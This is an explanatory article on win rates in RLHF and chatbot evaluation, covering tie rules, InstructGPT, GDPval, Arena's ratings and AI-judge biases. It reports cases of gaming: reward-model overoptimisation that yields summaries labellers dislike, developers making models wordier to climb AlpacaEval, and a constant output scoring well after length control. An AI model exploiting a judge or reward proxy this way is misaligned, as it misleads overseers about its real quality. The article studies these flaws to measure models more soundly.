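# Win rate: the pairwise-preference metric behind RLHF and chatbot evaluation

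## What a win rate is and how RLHF research came to use it

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one AI model's output to that of a baseline. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and the baseline may be an older model, a mix of models or human-written text. Researchers use win rates for tasks with no answer key, such as writing summaries, giving advice or making slide decks, where people find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to score either one. Early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are likely to prefer, reported win rates as their headline result. AI companies still quote them when they release new models.

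### Four choices and a formula

A win rate depends on the prompts (the requests that both sides answer), the baseline, the judge, and the rule for ties. Changing any of these can change the win rate even if the model stays the same, so a report of a "70% win rate" is incomplete unless it specifies all four.

The usual formula counts a tie as half a win. With *W* wins, *T* ties and *L* losses,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{W + T + L}$$

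Suppose a judge compares a new model with its baseline on 200 prompts, prefers the new model on 96, prefers the baseline on 80, and calls 24 ties. Four rules for counting ties are in use, and each gives a different result here.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win | (96 + 12) / 200 | 54% |
| Dropped from the count | 96 / 176 | 54.5% |
| No win | 96 / 200 | 48% |
| Full win ("wins or ties") | 120 / 200 | 60% |

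The lowest and highest figures differ by twelve points, although all of them come from the same verdicts. Under the half-win rule and the dropping rule, the score exceeds 50% exactly when wins outnumber losses. The other two rules lack that property. On wins alone, the new model scores 48% here, although it beats the baseline more often than it loses. On "wins or ties", two identical models that tied on 12% of prompts would each score 56%.

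The 200 prompts are also only a sample of what users might ask, so the 54% is subject to chance. If each comparison is scored as 1, ½ or 0, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.47. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 3.3 points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far, 6.5 points either way, from 47.5% to 60.5%. Since the interval includes 50%, the result does not establish a difference between the model and its baseline. With the same split of verdicts, that would take roughly 525 comparisons. The calculation assumes that comparisons are independent (verdicts from ten judges on one prompt provide less evidence than verdicts on ten prompts). It also covers only sampling error, not bias in the judge, which collecting more comparisons does not reduce.

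Small samples have led to generous interpretations of win rates. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) described a newly trained model's summaries as on par with human-written ones after human evaluators preferred the model's summaries 51.0 ± 5.0% of the time. The ± figure matches one standard error on 100 comparisons, which would put the 95% interval at about 41% to 61%. That range is compatible with parity, but also with a clear deficit or a clear lead.

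### The same question in training and in testing

RLHF runs on comparisons too. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. They sampled pairs of summaries and asked paid labellers which was better. On those answers they trained a reward model, a second model that reads a text and returns a single score. Its training minimises

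$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the post, *y_w* the summary that the labeller chose, *y_l* the one that the labeller rejected, *r* the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen summary's score rises above the other's. A difference between two scores therefore amounts to a predicted win probability: equal scores predict 50%, and a lead of one point predicts about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring outputs, with a penalty for straying far from where it began, because the reward model has learned only from a narrow range of texts.

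The win rate suits RLHF well because labellers answer the same question, "which is better?", first to provide the training signal and then again to test the result. If the training worked, people should choose the new outputs more often. But labellers will probably repeat in the evaluation any mistake they made while producing the training data, and there it counts as a win.

A reward-model score differs from a win rate, although people sometimes quote them together. It is a prediction of human preference that no human has checked on the output in question. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human reference summaries averaged zero. The prediction can also be wrong. The same team optimised a series of models to increasing degrees against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the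 references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

A win rate also differs from accuracy on a test with known answers because it has meaning only relative to a particular opponent. A model that answers 80% of the test questions correctly has the same accuracy however other models perform. A win rate can rise even if no answer becomes more correct.

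### Summaries against Reddit posters

The prompts in the 2020 study were Reddit posts, and the baseline was the summary each poster had written. The researchers kept only posts whose summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would matter less. The judges were contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. The researchers told them to look first for the essence of the post, then for clarity and accuracy, and to give less weight to whether the summary served the post's purpose, was concise and matched the post's style. Before seeing the post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

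Labellers preferred summaries by a model trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For a model ten times that size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, it was about 65%, even after a statistical correction for the model's longer summaries lowered it by about five points.

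Training on human comparisons had therefore improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size had. The team said it could not afford to test whether spending the same labelling budget on excellent example summaries would have worked as well. The human-written baseline was also modest. When labellers rated summaries singly on a seven-point scale, they gave full marks to 23% of the posters' summaries and 45% of the larger model's. On news articles the human references did even worse, and labellers preferred the article's first three sentences. The researchers examined 20 lopsided cases and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

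The judges also disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a shared set, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

### InstructGPT

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method from summaries to a wide range of requests. Its model, InstructGPT, was built from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which had learned to continue text and often ignored what users asked for. OpenAI customers supplied most of the prompts, and the evaluation used prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

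About 40 contractors did the labelling, after a screening test of how well they recognised sensitive content. For the final evaluation, they were to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. When they labelled the training data, however, they had been told to put helpfulness first, so training and evaluation used slightly different criteria.

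For its main charts the team chose a baseline from the middle of the field, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers that labellers had written. The best-known figures come from direct contests. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time. Against a GPT-3 whose prompt included worked examples of following instructions, the figure fell to 71 ± 4%, so a better prompt for the loser was worth 14 points. InstructGPT also won 78% and 79% of comparisons with two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the full-sized GPT-3, with less than a hundredth of its parameters. (The ± here marks a 95% interval. In the 2020 summarisation study the error bars show one standard error, about half as wide.)

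The team tested two objections to this result. The first was that customers had written most of the prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The second was that the model might have learned the quirks of its own labellers. Another group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, although they came from the same labour suppliers. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in the first group and 77.3% in the second. To save money, the team had only one labeller judge most comparisons.

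Ouyang and colleagues did not let the win rate stand in for everything they meant by alignment. Separate tests gave a more mixed picture:

- **Truthfulness.** On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41%.
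- **Toxicity.** It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.
- **Bias.** On two tests of social stereotypes it showed no significant improvement.

In the toxicity test, the model trained only to imitate labellers' answers was the least toxic, but labellers ranked it last, perhaps because its replies were very short or broken. Labellers also preferred the outputs of models trained with the basic form of RLHF, even though that training lowered scores on several benchmarks with known answers, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process reversed much of that drop.

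### GDPval: win rates against professionals

Researchers have since used the win rate to evaluate AI on office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and law. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and their finished documents, spreadsheets or designs are the baseline. Other members of the same occupation see the request and compare the unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. They judge the AI's work to be better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

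The main results use three outputs per model for each task, each judged by three graders. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, but they cover only 220 different tasks. The blinding was imperfect because a model's style could identify it, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, no more often than the contractors did in 2020 and 2022.

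OpenAI's headline figure for GDPval is "wins or ties", which gives the model the highest score of the four rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the paper, at 47.6%, so graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. The paper's appendix, however, defines "win rate" as how often graders rate the model's work better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard includes both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure. Epoch charts the win rate by default. Two correct GDPval figures for the same model can therefore differ by the full percentage of comparisons that were ties.

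A count of wins also treats every loss alike. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5 had done better than the human.

Scores have risen steeply since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If ties counted as half wins, GPT-5.5's score could be anywhere from 42% to 85%, depending on how many of those results were ties. If the scores are still based on 220 tasks, those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each have a margin of error of up to about five points either way, so the newer model's 1.9-point lead may be noise.

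Later announcements are harder to compare with these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in July, reports results on a variant named GDPval-AA v2 as Elo ratings, a chess-style scale of relative strength. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,747.8 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6. These ratings do not measure how often a model matches a professional. The announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted in October. OpenAI's economists still use the benchmark. Their *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that larger gains on GDPval go together with faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's frontier models.

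## How win rates become rankings, and when the opponent changes the result

There is a mathematical argument that win rate is the right score when only preference data is available. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) sets two conditions for scoring a model and proves that only a win rate, in a slightly broadened sense, meets both.

One condition, called preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, one possible output from the model and one from the baseline. It requires the score to rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's output. Otherwise a model could score well by producing only outputs that the judge dislikes.

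The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires each comparison to count in proportion to how often it comes up. If 70% of the prompts are about coding and 30% about cooking, the overall score must be 70% of the coding score plus 30% of the cooking score. The same weighting applies to a model that answers differently each time and to a baseline that mixes several models.

Together these conditions leave little freedom. Prevalence-consistency breaks any score down into an average over cases with one prompt and two outputs, and preference-consistency settles how the score behaves in each case. The result is

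$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the model's output, *y₀* the baseline's, and *p* the probability that the judge prefers *y*. Each 𝔼 stands for an average, and *h* can be any function that increases with *p*. If *h* leaves *p* unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

The choice of *h* can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while another has 99% on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The first model has the higher win rate, 60% against 59.5%. But if *h* is the logarithm of the odds, the second model scores much higher, because near-certain wins count for much more. Zhang and Ranganath show that standard RLHF, ignoring its penalty term, maximises this log-odds version, so researchers often train for one version of the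 win rate and report another.

The theorem also doesn't specify the prompts or the baseline, which the evaluator picks, or require the judge's preferences to be good. The choice of prompts alone can change the win rate a lot. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations.

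### From votes to ratings

The simplest way to rank many models is to compare them all with the same baseline and sort them by win rate. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, does this with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Arena, the website that Chiang and colleagues describe, has no fixed baseline. It began collecting votes in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena.

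A visitor to Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and learns the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they could not expect so many people to apply one grading scale. When they had graduate students fact-check and re-judge a sample of the comparisons, the students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

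To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength, ξ, and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

This is the same logistic function used in reward-model training, applied to whole AI models instead of single texts. Fitting the function means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

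The formula predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared directly. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, and under the Bradley-Terry model they multiply, so A's odds against C are 3.5 to 1, a win probability of about 78%. Without a rule like this, a ranking of the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard would need votes on all 90,951 possible pairs.

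Arena first used an online Elo system, which adjusts ratings after every contest, so that the order of the votes affects the result. It switched to fitting all the votes at once in December 2023 and reported more stable ratings, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement from the research group that then ran the site. The published scores still use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

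$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here *R* is the rating. On 22 November 2026, after 9.2 million votes, Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place on its text leaderboard with 1,527 points. The formula turns its lead over other models into these win rates:

| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Predicted win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
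| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

The top fifteen models are therefore nearly evenly matched. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated more than 200 points below the leader, should win more than a fifth of their contests.

Gaps of a few points may also be noise. In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) reported a margin of error of 7 points either way for one of its top models, based on 9,408 votes. Chiang and colleagues had designed the ranking to place one model above another only if their margins of error did not overlap. But the November 2026 overview gives each model its own rank, and lists two models with the same score of 1,512 in third and fourth place.

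### When there is no single order

The Bradley-Terry model builds in transitivity: if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Real preferences need not work like that. Take three models, three equally common prompts and a judge who ranks the answers as follows:

- Prompt 1: A, then B, then C
- Prompt 2: B, then C, then A
- Prompt 3: C, then A, then B

A beats B on two prompts out of three, B beats C on two out of three, and C beats A on two out of three. The judge has made no mistake and is perfectly consistent on each prompt. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is always 67% one way or the other. With a fixed baseline there is a clear ranking, but it depends entirely on the baseline:

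| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B, C, A |

Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds for individual outputs, one ideal model has the highest win rate against every baseline. In this example, that model would answer like A on the first prompt, B on the second and C on the third, and it would beat all three. The theorem does not help rank A, B and C themselves, which fall short on different prompts.

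Even without a fixed baseline, a model's rating still depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of C to the three models above, and every pair meets equally often. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, nearly 60 points above A, although A still beats B two times in three.

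Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), state that scores "remain unbiased" however often the site shows each model, because the fit gives more weight to votes on pairs that it seldom shows. This weighting corrects for how often each pair meets, but not for which models are in the pool. Chiang and colleagues accept that the Bradley-Terry model may not describe the votes exactly, and they calculate margins of error that stay valid even then. Those margins apply to the best-fitting strengths, which may still predict particular contests badly.

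### Twenty models, twenty baselines

How much this matters in practice depends on how far real judges depart from transitivity. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured this departure on AlpacaEval's prompts with 20 models. GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair of models. It saw each pair of outputs twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

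When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, its preferences were intransitive on 4% of prompts for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5% for three of similar strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23% in both cases. Position bias was part of the cause, but GPT-4 Turbo was occasionally intransitive even on prompts where the order of the outputs did not change its preferences.

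When Xu and colleagues averaged results over all prompts, they no longer found any three models that beat one another in a circle, though a few circles appeared when they showed each pair of outputs in only one, random order. The averaged win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

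Small discrepancies like this were enough to reorder the rankings. The team produced 20 rankings by using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two nearly equal models can swap places after a tiny change in their win rates. But they do mean that a difference of one or two places on a fixed-baseline leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

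Xu and colleagues then tried a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. They checked the new ranking against Arena's, which comes from human votes. The round-robin raised the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, from 0.814 to 0.854. With a correction for output length, the correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964. The length correction therefore helped much more than the round-robin did. A round-robin also needs 190 pairings for 20 models, while a fixed baseline needs 19. A tournament that matched each new model with about five opponents near its estimated strength did almost as well.

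Both judges are now old, and the stronger one was much more consistent, so current judges may well produce fewer circles. But better judges would not remove the three-prompt problem, because the judge in that example was already consistent.

### Private tests on Arena

Ratings also depend on which models companies choose to enter. Suppose a company privately tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. Each score reflects the version's strength plus some luck, and the highest score probably reflects more good luck than most. On average, the published rating will be too high.

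*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could do this on Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models there. They gathered records of 2 million contests and 243 models, and traced 27 anonymous variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic labs. The attributions relied on the models' answers about who had made them, which can be wrong.

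In its reply, Arena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing helps. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of its simulation but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

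Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants will be rated about 14 points too high, a little over two standard errors. But variants may also differ in how much Arena's voters like them, and that part of the gain does not fade. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues suspect that the winner may be best only at pleasing Arena's voters.

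"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested the effect of publishing only the best score on Arena itself, by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the scores did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the better of two scores still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

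Frequent testing also gives developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 30% combined. To measure how such data affects performance, they trained three copies of a language model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, the copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with known answers, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data improved performance on prompts like Arena's but did not improve general knowledge. Arena pointed out that the experiment involved no human votes, so the size of the gain on Arena itself remains uncertain.

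Models that leave the pool can distort ratings too. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. In a simulation with four models, they gave model B a 90% chance of beating model D on one type of task and a 20% chance on another, then shifted the prompts from the first type to the second. If D retires before the shift, B keeps its easy wins and never faces D on the tasks where D is better. Retiring D halfway through changed the final order of all four models.

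### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered in Arena was not the one people could download. The entry was labelled "Experimental", and Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview, which Willison also quoted, that the released version had no such tuning and was therefore "further down".

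In November 2026, the released Maverick ranked 260th of 427. Newer models account for much of its low rank, but it also ranked below Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model.

Arena has since tightened its rules. On 17 September 2025, it started filtering out voters with statistically abnormal patterns. The next day, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began labelling models "preliminary" if their makers had tested them anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes. By April 2026, Arena also required companies whose models appear on the leaderboard shortly before public release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. It now also keeps a public list of retired models.

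Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private result, and suggested limiting each company to three variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, still lets companies test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete.

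## How judges are swayed by position, length and their own style

Human judgments are slow and expensive. GDPval's expert graders needed over an hour per comparison, which is too long for a developer who wants to test every new version of a model. AI judges are fast and cheap. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik paid about a tenth of a cent per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.

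Much of the early evidence for trusting such judges came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81%. These figures exclude ties and comparisons in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers switched places. When both are included and counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people.

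Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Today's leading models are closely matched, so the 70% figure is the better guide to how useful a judge is for ranking them.

Zheng and colleagues also described position bias, length bias (their "verbosity bias") and self-preference (their "self-enhancement bias"). All three remain a concern. Google published guidance on auditing AI judges in October 2026, and *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that it warns of judges that favour longer answers, are swayed by the order of the options and score related models more highly.

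### Position and the swap test

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. The standard test shows a judge the same two outputs twice, in opposite orders. A judge that responds only to content will pick the same output both times.

Zheng and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were similar. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, and on 30% it chose whichever answer came first. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% and Claude-v1 on only 24%. Claude-v1's inconsistency came partly from favoring the name "Assistant A", and renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's instructions raised its consistency to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost of each call.

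*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with the same title as Soumik's paper, collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges. The team first repeated identical prompts to check that the reversals were not just random variation. Some judges leaned towards the first output on one task and towards the second on another, so a fixed correction for each judge would not work. The length of the outputs had little effect on position bias, but the difference in their quality had a strong effect. The effect of quality is partly built into the measurement, because the team estimated the quality gap from win rates that counted every reversed pair as a tie. A judge that often reversed its verdicts would therefore make any two models look similar in quality.

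The usual correction is to count a win only if the judge picks the same output in both orders, and to call every other pair a tie. This can produce many ties. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families of open-weight models reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs. For Google's Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%. A rate above 50% means that the judge is following position, because random indecision alone cannot produce it. If a judge picks a given output with probability *p* in either order, the chance that its two verdicts differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half.

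With so many ties, the choice of tie rule matters. Suppose the verdict reverses on 55% of pairs, and the new model wins 70% of the remaining 45%. Its win rate is 59% if ties count as half a win, 70% if they are dropped, 31.5% if only wins count, and 86.5% if ties count as wins. Swapping the order removes the advantage of going first, but it can't show which answer the judge would have preferred on the reversed pairs if position had not mattered.

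Showing each pair only once, in random order, also corrects for position bias and takes less computation. When the judge picks by position, each model then wins about half the time, so the expected win rate is the same 59%, but with more noise. Soumik tested newer judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found little position bias, with scores of at most 0.04, compared with 0.10 to 0.76 for a preference for certain formatting.

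### AlpacaEval and the length correction

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because it is longer. To isolate it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became ten items that made the same five points. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

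GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4's successor, was easier to sway with ordinary answers. It is both the baseline and the judge in AlpacaEval, which tests models on 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the new model's output is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the outputs but did not correct for length, because they had found that people had similar biases. They had built the benchmark to help develop one model, but once it became a public leaderboard, developers could move up the rankings by making their models wordier.

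Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both outputs were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \cdot \tanh\big(\Delta / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

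The *model* term is the difference in general strength between the model *m* and the baseline *b*, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

In the *length* term, Δ is the length of the model's output minus that of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model. The function tanh flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. If the other two terms cancel out and φ is 0.6, an output longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation has a 61% chance of winning. At two standard deviations the chance is 64%, and a third adds less than one percentage point.

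The *instruction* term accounts for some requests being harder than others for the baseline. γ is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and the ψ values measure how strongly that difficulty affects each model. The team estimated γ once from all the models together and then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

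To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 60% into 40%. They also added a mild penalty on large values of φ, because a developer could otherwise cut short a model's bad answers so that the regression would attribute those losses to length.

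To test the correction, the team told several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, win rate | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 10.9 |
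| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 0.7 |
| Claude 2.1, win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 12.1 |

Without the correction, one sentence of instructions moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers by 41 points. The correction cut that to about ten points and almost removed the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12. Dubois and colleagues report a larger overall reduction in spread, from 25% to 10%, because they measure it relative to each model's average score, which the correction raised for most models.

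Length control also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Length control does not prevent every kind of gaming, since a constant, uninformative output has reached a high length-controlled win rate.

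### When longer is better

A judge can be right to prefer a longer answer. Adding the oven temperature to a recipe, for example, makes it both longer and better. To account for this, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. In the paper's experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass.

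If that is right, setting the length term to zero overcorrects, because it removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each output with a baseline output of similar length. The judge then compares two real answers, so there is no need to predict its preference for an answer that no model wrote.

Comparing AI judges with people is another way to estimate how much of the preference for length is bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges in several languages, found that human annotators preferred the longer response about 60% of the time on average. Ten of the twelve AI judges favoured it more often than that. When the humans called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response about 69% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of bias than a general preference for long answers, because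 people apparently didn't think the extra length made those responses better. Dubois and colleagues' results also suggest bias, since removing GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length brought its ranking closer to that of Arena's human voters.

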